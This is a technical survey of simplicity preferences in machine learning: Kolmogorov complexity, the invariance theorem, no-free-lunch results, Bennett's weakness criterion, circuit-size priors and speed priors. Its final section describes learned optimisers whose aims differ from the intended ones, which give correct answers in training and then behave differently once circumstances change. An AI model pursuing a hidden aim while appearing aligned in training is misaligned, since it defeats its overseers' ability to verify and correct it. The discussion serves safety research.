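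The researchers varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns, then compared the predicted and observed data set sizes at which the network switched features. To find where each switch occurred, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded which shuffle reduced accuracy most. The correlation between predicted and observed switches was 0.976. As predicted, the network switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and it kept using shape until it had more data when there were more watermark patterns. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only rules that use entirely separate features. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

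### Program length or ease of learning

Neither of the 2026 studies measures program length, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate the description length of the rules their models learned. Counting parameters would not reveal that length, because every full-context model in the experiment had the same number of parameters, whether or not it followed the shortcut. The results fit the theorem but do not test its condition that the shortcut is shorter.

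In some of the six cases, it is doubtful that the shortcut is shorter than the intended rule. In the fifth case, the intended rule is to add two digits, which the model also has to do in many other places in the trace. The shortcut is to find all the inner results equal to 0 and add up their positions. It is hard to see why this would take fewer bits, yet the model followed it in 69.7% of its answers. The model may have learned this shortcut more because of how gradient descent works than because of description length.

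Marty and colleagues estimate description lengths with a method called prequential coding. To measure the shape rule, they first shuffle the other features so that only shape is informative. They then train a network on a few examples, count the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels using its predictions, train a new network with that batch included, and repeat. The rule's description length is the total number of bits minus the number the final network would have needed for the same labels. This estimate depends on how easily networks learn the rule, so a rule they learn from few examples counts as short.

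This is a legitimate code, because a sender and a receiver who both know the training procedure could use it to transmit the labels. But the training procedure takes the place of the programming language, so the lengths may be very different from those in Python. Addition modulo 113 takes one line of Python, but if a network guesses at random until it has seen 1,500 examples, as the grokking experiments suggest it might, the prequential code length of the same rule is more than 10,000 bits.

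The correlation of 0.976 therefore shows that the number of examples a network needs to learn each feature separately predicts which feature it will use when it has a choice. This wasn't certain in advance, but it relates one fact about training to another, not to program length. The watermark results come closest to a test of program length. Random patterns can't be compressed, so a rule that must distinguish more of them is longer in any ordinary programming language. Networks took longer to adopt such rules.

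The training procedure serves as the language, so changing it can change which rule is short. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining on a large and varied data set can make a network more reliable. The network may already have learned much of what the intended rule requires, so it needs fewer new examples to learn that rule instead of a shortcut. The researchers did not test this explanation. By the same formula, pretraining could also make the complex rule shorter, and the network would then stop using the intended rule sooner.

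## How the choice of language decides which program is shortest

In Python, a list of the two strings 01 and 0011 is shorter than a test for the pattern 0^n1^n, but in a language of grammars the pattern is shorter. Two learners that use these different languages can therefore be given the same 31 labelled strings, each choose the shortest program that fits, and classify 000111 differently. If both languages are general-purpose programming languages, the lengths can differ only by a limited amount.

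### The invariance theorem

A language is universal if one can write a program in it for anything that a computer can compute. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in a universal language A, and K_B(x) the length in another universal language B. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the usual proof. Since B is universal, one can write a B program that runs any A program. Putting this translator in front of the shortest A program for x gives a B program for x, so K_B(x) is at most K_A(x) plus the length of the translator. A translator from B to A bounds K_A(x) in the same way, and c is the length of the longer translator.

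Suppose each translator between languages A and B takes 300 bits, and two rules, P and Q, fit all the data so far. Language A has built-in commands that make P easy to write. Language B lacks them, and its shortest program for P is the translator followed by the program for P in A.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule P | 100 bits | 400 bits |
| Rule Q | 250 bits | 250 bits |

A learner that uses language A chooses program P, and one that uses language B chooses program Q. In the weighted vote, the odds are 2^150 to 1 in favour of P under A, and 2^150 to 1 in favour of Q under B.

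The amount of data needed to undo this depends on the labels. If P is the true rule and every label is correct, the first example on which the two rules disagree eliminates Q, however large its lead. If they disagree on 5% of inputs, eliminating Q takes 20 examples on average, and 90 are enough with 99% probability.

With 10% of labels wrong, a two-part code needs more examples. A label that agrees with a rule adds 0.15 bits to that rule's total, and one that contradicts it adds 3.32 bits. On inputs where the rules disagree, nine labels in ten agree with P, so P gains about 2.5 bits per input on average. P makes up the 150 bits after about 59 such inputs, or roughly 1,200 examples in all.

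Eliminating Q may not be enough, because other wrong rules may also be shorter than P in language B. Under the Occam bound, a learner needs about 7,200 examples to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence when the target takes 100 bits, and about 28,000 when it takes 400. Translators between everyday programming languages are much longer than 300 bits. A compact interpreter for a small language might take a hundred lines of Python, or some 24,000 bits, which would add about 1.7 million examples to the number required. The actual difference in program length is usually smaller, since a programmer can often write the rule directly in the new language.

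If two programs agree on every input in the training domain, no amount of data from that domain will distinguish them. The choice between an intended rule and a shortcut can therefore depend permanently on which commands the language has.

### Is there an objective simplicity?

The constant c depends on which two languages are compared. Sterkenburg points out that if the languages are chosen first, the difference in description length per symbol approaches zero as a sequence grows. But if the sequence is chosen first, one can then pick two languages that make the difference as large as one likes.

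We can add a one-bit program, 0, that computes rule Q to language A, and put a 1 in front of every existing program. The new language is still universal and prefix-free, and it can express everything that A can with one extra bit. But Q now takes 1 bit and P takes 101. Muhlstein proves that, for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, some universal language gives those hypotheses whatever relative lengths we want.

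Muhlstein argues that every language is the simplest when measured in its own terms, because expressing programs in any other language requires a translator. The new language may seem contrived next to A, but a person who grew up with it would find the one-bit command for Q natural and would have to spell Q out at length when writing in A.

Sterkenburg's objection goes further. Each universal language gives a version of Solomonoff's vote with its own weights. One can also assign weights to the possible sources directly, using any computable formula that gives every source some weight, without mentioning program length. Sterkenburg proved in earlier work that both methods produce the same set of predictors. A preference for complicated-looking sources is therefore also a preference for short programs in some language.

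The proof that the vote eventually predicts well requires only that every source has some weight. If a learner swaps the weights of a 10-bit source and a 1,000-bit source, it will still converge when either is the true source. The swap raises Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error from about 7 to 693 if the 10-bit source is true, and lowers it from 693 to about 7 if the 1,000-bit source is true. Sterkenburg concludes that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation.

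Defenders sometimes treat Solomonoff's vote as an ideal that working methods should approximate. Sterkenburg considers this advice almost empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation of the vote in some universal language. He also cites a dilemma that the philosopher S. Neth described in 2023. Defenders usually answer the problem of language by saying that different versions of the vote agree in the limit, and the problem of computability by using an approximation. But computable approximations that start from different languages need not agree even in the limit, so a defender can't give both answers.

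### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every preference among rules, including a preference for short ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues distinguish two versions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024). David Wolpert's 1996 theorem treats all possible labellings of the inputs as equally likely, so every learner averages 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about unseen inputs. The other version assumes no distribution over problems. For every learner, there is a task on which it is likely to do badly but some other learner would do perfectly.

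Wolpert's theorem is easy to check in the earlier case of three yes/no questions, where eight rules fit the five examples and three inputs remain unlabelled. Suppose the shortest program answers yes to all three. It gets all three right under one of the eight rules, two right under three, one right under three and none right under one, an average of 1.5. Any other set of three answers has the same distribution of scores. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* (artint.info) points out that this holds even when the competing predictor does worst on the training data.

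Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with the Occam bound. The theorem assumes that labels are random, like coin tosses, so the learner almost never finds a program short enough for the bound to be useful. Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on whether real problems resemble random labellings.

### Simple classes and simple models

Statistical learning theory, the main mathematical theory of machine learning, seems to justify preferring simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives two norms from the theory, which are to keep the model simple and to trade fit for simplicity. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that these norms concern classes of rules, and that no comparable theorem favours a simple individual rule.

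The theory measures the simplicity of a class of rules by its capacity. For yes-or-no labels, this is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate three suitably placed points in a plane in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their capacity is three. The central theorem is that if the capacity is finite, then with enough independent examples the training error is close to the true error for every rule in the class, whatever the distribution. If the capacity is infinite, no number of examples guarantees this.

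The members of a simple class need not be simple, as Shalizi's 1,229 rules showed. Conversely, as Sterkenburg and his co-authors note, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but their capacity is infinite, because for suitable points some value of α will produce any pattern of positive and negative values. (Counting bits instead of parameters gives a better answer here. There are 2^n ways to label n points, so most of them require a value of α that takes about n bits to write.)

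Large neural networks can fit randomly labelled images almost perfectly, so the class of functions they can learn is not simple. Yet they predict well on new inputs after fitting correct labels. Many researchers explain this by saying that training selects a simple function from the many that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" then means a small weight norm, smoothness or low Kolmogorov complexity, and that calling these properties simplicity does not show why they should lead to good predictions.

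The Occam bound gives every program a limit on its error rate, and the limit is lower for shorter programs. Suppose a program fits 10,000 examples and takes 1,000 bits in one language and 10 bits in another. The bound limits its error rate to 7.0% in the first language and 0.1% in the second. The program makes the same predictions in both languages, so its true error rate is the same, and the difference between the limits comes only from the choice of language.

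The difference arises because, in the second language, the program belongs to a set of at most 1,024 programs. Choosing that language before seeing the data was a risk, because almost every other rule would have had a longer description in it. A learner can also prepare several languages in advance and choose among them after seeing the data, provided it counts the bits needed to name its choice. With 1,024 languages, this adds 10 bits to every program. The bound therefore supports the claim that the theorems give stronger guarantees for programs in a small set fixed in advance.

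Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that bounds of this kind are tight only if the rules that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem. This is true before training, but once a learner has a 1,000-bit program that fits 10,000 labels, it no longer has to assume that the labels are compressible, because the program is a compressed description of them. The limit of 7% then requires only that the examples are independent and the language was fixed in advance. It is a guarantee about an individual program, although the proof uses a class of programs. It doesn't explain why a short program fits the data.

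They consider several answers. One is that the world is simple, and the philosopher E. K. Chen has proposed as a fundamental principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. They find the assumption of a simple world too strong, and point out that it can't help explain the success of machine learning if that success is the evidence for it. A second answer is that people create simple patterns when they collect, sort and standardise data. A third is that particular kinds of data, such as photographs, have a structure that suits particular learners, in which case there may be no general principle.

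### Real data sets are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on practice because real data look nothing like random labellings. They first prove a version of the theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the labels of n examples are chosen at random from C classes. With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier then needs an average of at least

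log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c) / n

bits to encode each label, where K is the length of the classifier in bits and c is a small constant. Guessing takes log₂ C bits. For 10,000 yes-or-no labels, a 1,000-bit classifier can therefore save at most about 0.1 bits per label, and for a million labels at most about 0.001. If a classifier saves much more than this, the labels were almost certainly not random.

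They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets. As in a two-part code, the network's probabilities determine how many bits each label takes, and the total also includes the network's compressed weights and the code for its architecture and for decompression. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and for most of the data tables they tried, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels.

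Whether a network compresses a dataset's labels depends much less on the choice of language than the ranking of two similar programs does. Suppose that 50,000 labels from ten classes take 166,000 bits to list and 80,000 to encode with a network. Changing to a language that needs a 24,000-bit translator still leaves a saving of at least 62,000 bits. The translator would have to be at least 86,000 bits long to eliminate the saving. Such a language is mathematically possible, as sceptics point out, but no one uses one.

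Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one preference suits many kinds of data by giving tables to networks designed for pictures. They turned each row of a table, such as one of airline delays or advertisement clicks, into a small image with one pixel per column. These networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, but such patterns are meaningless in these images. The networks still predicted well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. In other experiments, even language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

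A general preference for simplicity can also replace some choices that people make by hand. Practitioners usually fit a low-degree polynomial to a few points and a higher-degree one to many. Goldblum and colleagues used a single high-degree polynomial and penalised each coefficient by an amount that grew with the square of the degree of its term. This polynomial matched or beat the low-degree one on small samples and the unpenalised high-degree one on large samples. They got a similar result by combining a small image network with a large one and penalising reliance on the large one.

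They also calculate that if you chose the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples, there is a 99% probability that its measured error would be less than 3.4 percentage points below its true error, though the formula they use gives 2.4. The number of models matters little because identifying one of 100 million takes only 27 bits.

This is good evidence against Wolpert's assumption of random labellings. It is weaker evidence that one preference is best everywhere, since a network can do much better than guessing on tabular data and still be a poor choice for it. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a finding by Teney and colleagues that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for images but not for tabular data. There may also be a selection effect, because people publish and reuse data sets on which prediction works. The compression results concern labels from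 the training distribution, so they can't show which of two rules will hold outside it.

### Choosing the weakest hypothesis

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes to replace length with weakness. His languages have a finite vocabulary of basic facts, each true or false in each state of the world. A statement is a set of these facts that can all be true together. Its description length is the number of facts in it, and its extension is the set of all statements that contain those facts. The weakness of a statement is the size of its extension, so a weak statement leaves many possibilities open.

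Strings of three bits can be described with a vocabulary of six facts, one for each value of each bit. The statement "the first bit is 1" has length 1. Each of the other two bits can be 0, 1 or unspecified, so the statement's weakness is 3 × 3 = 9. Adding "the second bit is 0" increases the length to 2 and reduces the weakness to 3. In this vocabulary, the shortest statement is always the weakest.

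With other vocabularies, the two measures can rank hypotheses differently. In Bennett's example, two hypotheses fit the same task. One consists of a single fact, z, and the other of two facts, j and k. Of the six full descriptions he lists, two contain z and four contain both j and k, so the longer hypothesis is the weaker one.

A task in his sense is a set of situations together with the correct decisions in them, where a decision is a statement that completes a situation. A hypothesis fits the task if, in those situations, it permits exactly the correct decisions. A larger task, called a parent, adds more situations, and the hypothesis generalises if it fits the parent too. Bennett assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Suppose there are N statements outside the known situations and a hypothesis permits m of them. He puts the probability that it generalises at

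2^m / 2^N.

Each additional statement that a hypothesis permits would then double its chance of success, so the learner should always choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data. Length is related to this probability only where it happens to correlate with weakness.

### What the uniform assumption contributes

If all tasks are equally likely, one would expect a no-free-lunch result, in which no hypothesis is better than another. Bennett's theorem avoids this only because its proof uses a looser standard of success than his definition. The definition requires the correct decisions to match exactly what the hypothesis permits, but the proof's count of 2^m includes every set of correct decisions that lies entirely within what the hypothesis permits.

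Suppose there is one new situation with two possible decisions, x and y. A permissive hypothesis allows both, and a narrow one allows only x.

| Correct decisions | Hypothesis that matches exactly | Hypothesis that the proof counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | Both |
| x only | Narrow | Both |
| y only | Neither | Permissive |
| x and y | Permissive | Permissive |

The proof gives the permissive hypothesis a probability of 4/4 and the narrow one 2/4. With exact matching, each succeeds in one case out of four. In general, a hypothesis matches exactly one set of correct decisions for any given set of situations, so if all sets are equally likely, all hypotheses that fit the known task have the same chance of success.

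The looser standard favours permissive hypotheses by definition, because a hypothesis that allows everything can never exclude a correct decision. Bennett accepts that, without any data, the best hypothesis is the empty one. But the empty hypothesis doesn't help in choosing between x and y when only x is correct. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) restates the definition in similar terms and again requires an exact match. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) keeps both the uniform assumption and the claim about weakness.

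*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) defends the assumption that tasks are uniformly distributed by arguing that under any other distribution the environment would favour some goals over others. But a distribution over tasks that is uniform in one vocabulary is not uniform in another, and the compression results are strong evidence that real problems are not drawn uniformly in any ordinary language.

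Weakness also depends on the vocabulary. If we add a seventh fact, "all the bits are 1", to the three-bit example, that fact by itself is a statement with a weakness of 8, because it can be combined with any combination, including none, of the three matching facts about single bits. The statement "the first two bits are 1" now has a weakness of 5, even though it allows both 110 and 111, while "all the bits are 1" allows only 111. Bennett's measure therefore favours the more specific explanation here, although he summarises his proposal as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

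### The binary arithmetic experiment

Bennett also compared the two preferences on addition and multiplication. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the answer, so there were 16 correct strings for each operation. He removed the same bit from every string, and the learner had to restore it. In each trial, a program drew a random subset of the 16 examples and found the weakest and the shortest hypotheses that fitted it. A hypothesis counted as successful only if the complete strings it permitted were exactly the 16 correct ones. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

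| Examples seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest, but neither extreme is very informative. The lowest ratio comes from success rates of 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error, and the highest comes from rates of 5% and 1%, where few trials succeeded. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest hypothesis succeeded two to three times as often, and with 14 the difference is clear for both operations.

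Bennett also reports the average share of the correct strings that a hypothesis permitted. After six examples of addition, it was 75% for the weakest hypothesis and 48% for the shortest. This measure automatically favours weak hypotheses because it does not penalise them for also permitting wrong strings. The success rates in the table do not have this problem, since they require an exact match.

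The experiment does not test the theorem, because the tasks were far from uniformly distributed. The larger task was always addition or multiplication, and only the choice of examples was random. The results show that weakness was the better guide for two arithmetic operations in one logical language. "Shortest" here means the shortest formula in that language, and a programming language with a built-in plus sign would rank the hypotheses differently. DeepMind's Apperception Engine infers rules from sequences. Bennett attributes its success to a language that suits those sequences and to rules that apply to every case, which makes its hypotheses weak. The same language would not help with tasks it can't describe this way.

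### The size principle

The size principle, a well-known argument in Bayesian statistics, supports the opposite preference. Suppose someone draws numbers at random from an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100 and gets 20, 70 and 40. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the 10 multiples of ten. Each draw has probability 1/50 if the set is the even numbers and 1/10 if it is the multiples of ten, so the three draws are 5³ = 125 times as likely under the multiples of ten. Bennett's rule would choose the even numbers, because that set permits more numbers.

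The same effect occurs in a two-part code. Each number takes log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits to encode under "even" and log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits under "multiple of ten". If "multiple of ten" takes 20 bits more to write than "even", it gives the shorter total description from the ninth number onwards.

The principle depends on how the examples are chosen. If someone instead picks numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the set and labels each as inside or outside it, the size of the set has no effect. Under both hypotheses, 20, 70 and 40 are inside the set, so these examples don't change the hypotheses' relative weights. For a number such as 36, either label would rule out one of the hypotheses. Most of the learners described so far receive labelled inputs of this kind.

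Bennett's learner is given every correct decision for each situation it has seen, which rules out any hypothesis that permits an incorrect decision in those situations. The remaining hypotheses differ only in situations it hasn't seen. The size principle can't choose between them, because its evidence against a large set is that some members are still missing after many draws, and there are no draws from unseen situations.

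## Counting gates or running time instead of program length

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose measuring simplicity by the number of logic gates in a circuit instead of by program length. They do so partly because anyone can make a favourite rule short by adding a special command for it to the programming language. This is impossible with two-input gates, which can compute only 16 different functions. A circuit also always finishes, in time proportional to its number of gates, whereas a short program may run for ever.

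The choice of gates still matters a little, and it can change which of two rules counts as simpler. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and at most five NAND gates can replace any other two-input gate. Using only NAND gates therefore makes a circuit at most five times as large. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Testing whether five bits contain an odd number of 1s takes 4 XOR gates, and testing whether six bits are all 1 takes 5 AND gates. With only NAND gates, the standard circuits for these two tests have 16 and 10 gates, so the second rule becomes the simpler one.

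### Parity with and without a loop

The first of these tests is parity. A circuit can compute the parity of n bits with n−1 gates by applying XOR to the first two bits, then to the result and the third bit, and so on. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the answer depends on every bit and each gate combines at most two wires into one. In Python, the eight-character expression `sum(x)%2` computes parity for every n, using a loop hidden inside `sum`.

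The seven-gate circuit for 8-bit strings gives no answer for 9-bit strings, because it has no wire for the ninth bit. Adding spare wires does not solve the problem. Suppose the circuit has 64 input wires, and every training string has 8 bits followed by 56 zeros. The smallest circuit that fits ignores the last 56 wires, because including them would take 56 more gates, and it is wrong half the time on random 64-bit strings. A preference for short Python programs favours the intended rule here, because the program needs extra characters to ignore the later bits.

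### Counting circuits

Small circuits have an in-domain guarantee for the same reason as short programs, which is that there are few of them. Let n be the number of input bits, s the number of gates and N the number of training examples. The first NAND gate can take each of its two inputs from any of n wires, the second from any of n+1, and so on. One of the n+s wires then serves as the output. By Wyeth and Sturtivant's count, there are therefore at most

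(n+s) × n² × (n+1)² × … × (n+s−1)²

circuits with s gates, so it takes at most (2s+1) × log₂(n+s) bits to specify one, plus a few bits for the number s. Putting this length into the Occam bound gives

error ≤ ((2s+1) × ln(n+s) + ln(1/δ)) / N,

apart from those few bits. When s is at least as large as n, the bound is of order s log s / N.

If the learner may use all 16 kinds of gate, each gate takes four more bits. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for the parity circuit then depends on the width of the input as follows:

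| Input bits | XOR gates | Bits to specify the circuit | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 265 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,830 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 25,000 | no information |

The Python program takes 64 bits at every width, and its limit stays at 0.5%. The circuit for 1,000 bits is very repetitive, so a language with a "repeat" instruction, like the one Chatterjee and Sudijono used for networks, could describe it briefly. A learner that counts gates still counts every repeated gate.

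A circuit can also fit its data by storing them. To store one input whose label is 1, it has to check all n bits of the input. This takes at most n NOT gates, n−1 AND gates and an OR gate to attach the result, or 2n gates in all. If half of 10,000 random labels are 1 and the inputs have 20 bits, storing them takes up to 200,000 gates. Circuits that share gates between entries can be much smaller. However, there are 2^10,000 ways to label the inputs and only about 2^9,600 circuits with 600 NAND gates or fewer, so almost no labelling has a circuit that small. In general, memorising N arbitrary labels takes at least on the order of N/log N gates. A known construction achieves this order for a complete table of all 2^n inputs, using only about 2^n/n gates.

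A circuit that has to be this large takes about N bits to specify, so its Occam bound is no better than 69%, the same as for a program as long as the list of labels. Parity on 20 bits takes 76 NAND gates, which take about 880 bits to specify. With 900 examples, it is already very unlikely that a circuit of that size or smaller fits all the labels by chance. Wrong labels also do similar harm, as Harel and colleagues proved for the smallest networks that fit them.

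Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the size of the smallest fitting circuit is computable, because a learner can try all circuits in order of size. This takes far too long for all but tiny circuits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey what is known about faster methods. If standard conjectures in cryptography are true, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule that has a reasonably small circuit. Encryption depends on small circuits whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and an efficient learner could predict those outputs. By Blumer and colleagues' theorem, an efficient method for finding even roughly the smallest fitting circuit would be such a learner. More restricted kinds of circuit may be easier to learn. Goldberg and colleagues also describe results in which a learner can be built from an algorithm that only distinguishes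 compressible data from random data, without outputting a short description.

### A prior over circuits

Wyeth and Sturtivant define a prior based on circuit size. In one version, they draw the number of gates s with probability 2^(−(s+1)), then pick a circuit with s gates at random. The prior weight of a rule is the total probability of all circuits that compute it. As in Solomonoff's vote, a rule gains weight from having a small circuit and from having many circuits.

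Adding a gate reduces a single circuit's weight much more than adding a bit reduces a program's. With 20 input bits, a circuit of 77 NAND gates has roughly 1/19,000 of the weight of one with 76. Repeating a step might add half a bit to a program but dozens of gates to a circuit, so the two priors can differ enormously on rules that repeat a step.

Their theorems concern the smallest circuit rather than the full vote. The learner goes through the complete table of a rule's answers in a fixed order and predicts each entry from the smallest circuit that fits the earlier ones. If several circuits of the smallest size disagree, the prediction counts as a tie, not as an error. After each error, no circuit of the current size fits, so the size must increase by at least one gate. The size starts at zero and never exceeds s, the size of the smallest circuit for the whole table, so the learner makes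 at most s errors. For parity on 20 bits, that is at most 76 errors in 1,048,576 predictions. The learner also makes at least s/(2n) errors, because correcting one entry takes at most about 2n more gates.

Ties explain why this looks much better than the exponential worst case for a learner that follows the shortest program. Many circuits can have the same size, and the only general limit on the number of ties is the number of rules with circuits that small. To cover ties as well, Wyeth and Sturtivant assume that the probabilities of the different circuit sizes stay the same as the inputs get wider. They then prove that the share of correct predictions approaches 100% with a probability that approaches one.

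That assumption excludes rules like parity in practice. A rule that depends on all n bits needs at least n−1 gates, and the version of the prior above gives all circuits of at least that size a combined probability of 2^(−(n−1)). For 20 bits, this is about one in 524,000. The theorem therefore applies to a setting where nearly every rule ignores most of its input. A weaker theorem allows circuits to grow, but more slowly than the table, and it limits only the errors, not the ties.

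Both theorems need a separate prior for each input width. The nearest equivalent for programs is KT, a measure that the computer scientist Eric Allender introduced. It adds a program's length to the time the program takes to produce any one entry of the table. KT and circuit size are related, but the known bounds between them are loose, and Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two are different concepts.

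### Why speed alone favours a table

Preferring fast programs regardless of length usually leads to memorisation. Suppose a learner has 1,000 random 64-bit strings labelled by parity. Any program that computes parity has to read all 64 bits, but a table arranged as a tree of yes/no questions about single bits can find the right entry after about ten questions. The table is therefore faster than the parity program on every training example, and it stays faster until the examples fill a large part of the input space.

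Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) and adds another about loops. A program with every repetition of a loop written out runs faster than one that checks each time whether to continue, but it fails on any input that needs more repetitions than any training example did. The parity circuit has the same limitation.

His main example is a program that simulates spheres bouncing in a box. If spheres collide only with their near neighbours during training, a fast program checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. 1,000 spheres form 499,500 pairs. Suppose only 3,000 of those pairs come close in training. A circuit needs a separate block of gates for each pair it checks, so the smallest circuit has 3,000 blocks instead of 499,500. A short program would run the same few lines for every pair.

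Hubinger also replies to this example that the small circuit would still handle collisions at new positions among the same neighbours, and that training data with plenty of mixing would force it to check the other pairs. Circuit size is closer to program length than speed is, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. Only finitely many circuits have s gates, so weights based on s alone can add up to one. Infinitely many programs can have the same running time, so a prior on running time must also account for length.

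### Length plus the logarithm of time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined the two in a measure called Kt. In the notation of Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the complexity of a string x is the smallest value of

|p| + log₂ t(p, x)

over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time is equivalent to adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes a trillion steps has a total of 140, while a 130-bit program that takes a thousand steps has the same total.

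The logarithm comes from a way of searching through programs without getting stuck on those that never stop. Phase i of the search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. A program that prints x in t steps therefore finishes in the first phase numbered at least |p| + log₂ t. The first k phases together take about k × 2^(k+1) steps, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find the program and run it. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the search can take about 62 billion steps.

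This penalty on time is too small to favour memorising for long. In the earlier case of addition modulo 97, a 200-bit rule became shorter than a list of the examples at the eleventh example. If the rule took a trillion steps and the list only 256, the rule would still have the lower total from the twelfth example onward. In the case of the spheres, checking 3,000 pairs instead of 499,500 cuts the time by a factor of 167, which lowers the penalty by about seven bits. A program that checks only those 3,000 pairs would therefore be preferred only if it were less than about seven bits longer than the general one.

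### Speed priors and their error bounds

Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objects that Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative starts from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. He restates this postulate in *The New AI* (2003).

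He describes the prior as the output of a program written by coin tosses. The program starts with a budget of one step. Whenever the budget runs out, a coin toss decides whether the budget doubles or the program stops. Whenever the program needs another bit of its own code, a coin toss supplies the bit, and the budget is halved.

Each bit of code therefore reduces the probability twice, once because the toss has to come out right and once because the smaller budget requires another lucky toss to restore it. As Filan and colleagues show, the prior is equal, up to a constant factor, to the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t over all programs that print the string. They propose a variant, S_Kt, that counts the length only once, as Kt does:

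S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x) over all programs p that print x.

A 10-bit program that takes 32,768 steps and a 20-bit program that takes 32 steps have equal weight in S_Kt. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior gives the shorter, slower program 1,024 times the weight of the other, so despite its name, it puts more emphasis on length relative to speed than S_Kt does.

The argument that limits Solomonoff's vote to L mistakes also works here. If an L-bit program prints the first m symbols of the true sequence in t steps, its weight in S_Kt is 2^(−L)/t instead of 2^(−L), so the limit for the first m predictions rises to L + log₂ t mistakes. For a 100-bit program that takes m² steps, the limit is 140 mistakes in a million predictions and 180 in a trillion, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's vote. With Schmidhuber's prior, the length counts twice, so the limit is about 2L + log₂ t. Filan and colleagues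 prove that both priors make only a logarithmic number of mistakes on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time (in at most a fixed power of m steps).

The priors differ when the sequence is partly random. For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues compare the vote with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. If one can calculate those probabilities in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor, the expected extra loss over m predictions is at most

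2D + 2√(E × D),

where E is the ideal predictor's expected loss and D grows like log m. Their method gives no useful limit for Schmidhuber's prior. A run of m fair coin tosses has probability 2^(−m), but a program that prints it usually needs about m bits, and its weight in Schmidhuber's prior is then about 2^(−2m). The shortfall grows with every toss. They suspect that no comparable result holds for his prior, but they leave the question open.

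Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's. For a string of m symbols, the method in the proof takes time exponential in m for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential in m for S_Kt. Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's construction would use it to produce a sequence that takes only polynomial time to print and on which the vote is wrong at every step, contradicting the logarithmic limit on errors. On sequences that can be printed in polynomial time, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes polynomial time and computing S_Kt takes exponential time.

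These theorems do not settle whether fast explanations are more likely to be true. Schmidhuber considers it plausible that a machine with limited resources computes the universe, which would make fast explanations more likely. Hubinger points out that the basic equations of particle physics fit on a page but are notoriously slow to simulate, and that nature shows no sign of using the known approximations. He adds that animals and brains evolved to save energy, so favouring fast explanations may work better for them than for fundamental physics.

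### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an optimiser

Researchers in AI safety have debated whether a preference for small circuits would exclude one kind of shortcut, the learned optimiser. This is a program, found by training, that itself searches for actions or rules that serve some aim. If its aim differs from the intended one, it may still give the right answers in training, because training selects against programs that answer badly, but it may behave differently once circumstances change. The Occam bound does not exclude this, and even within the training distribution it can hardly rule out rare failures. For a circuit of a million gates, guaranteeing fewer than one error in a million inputs takes about 26 trillion examples.

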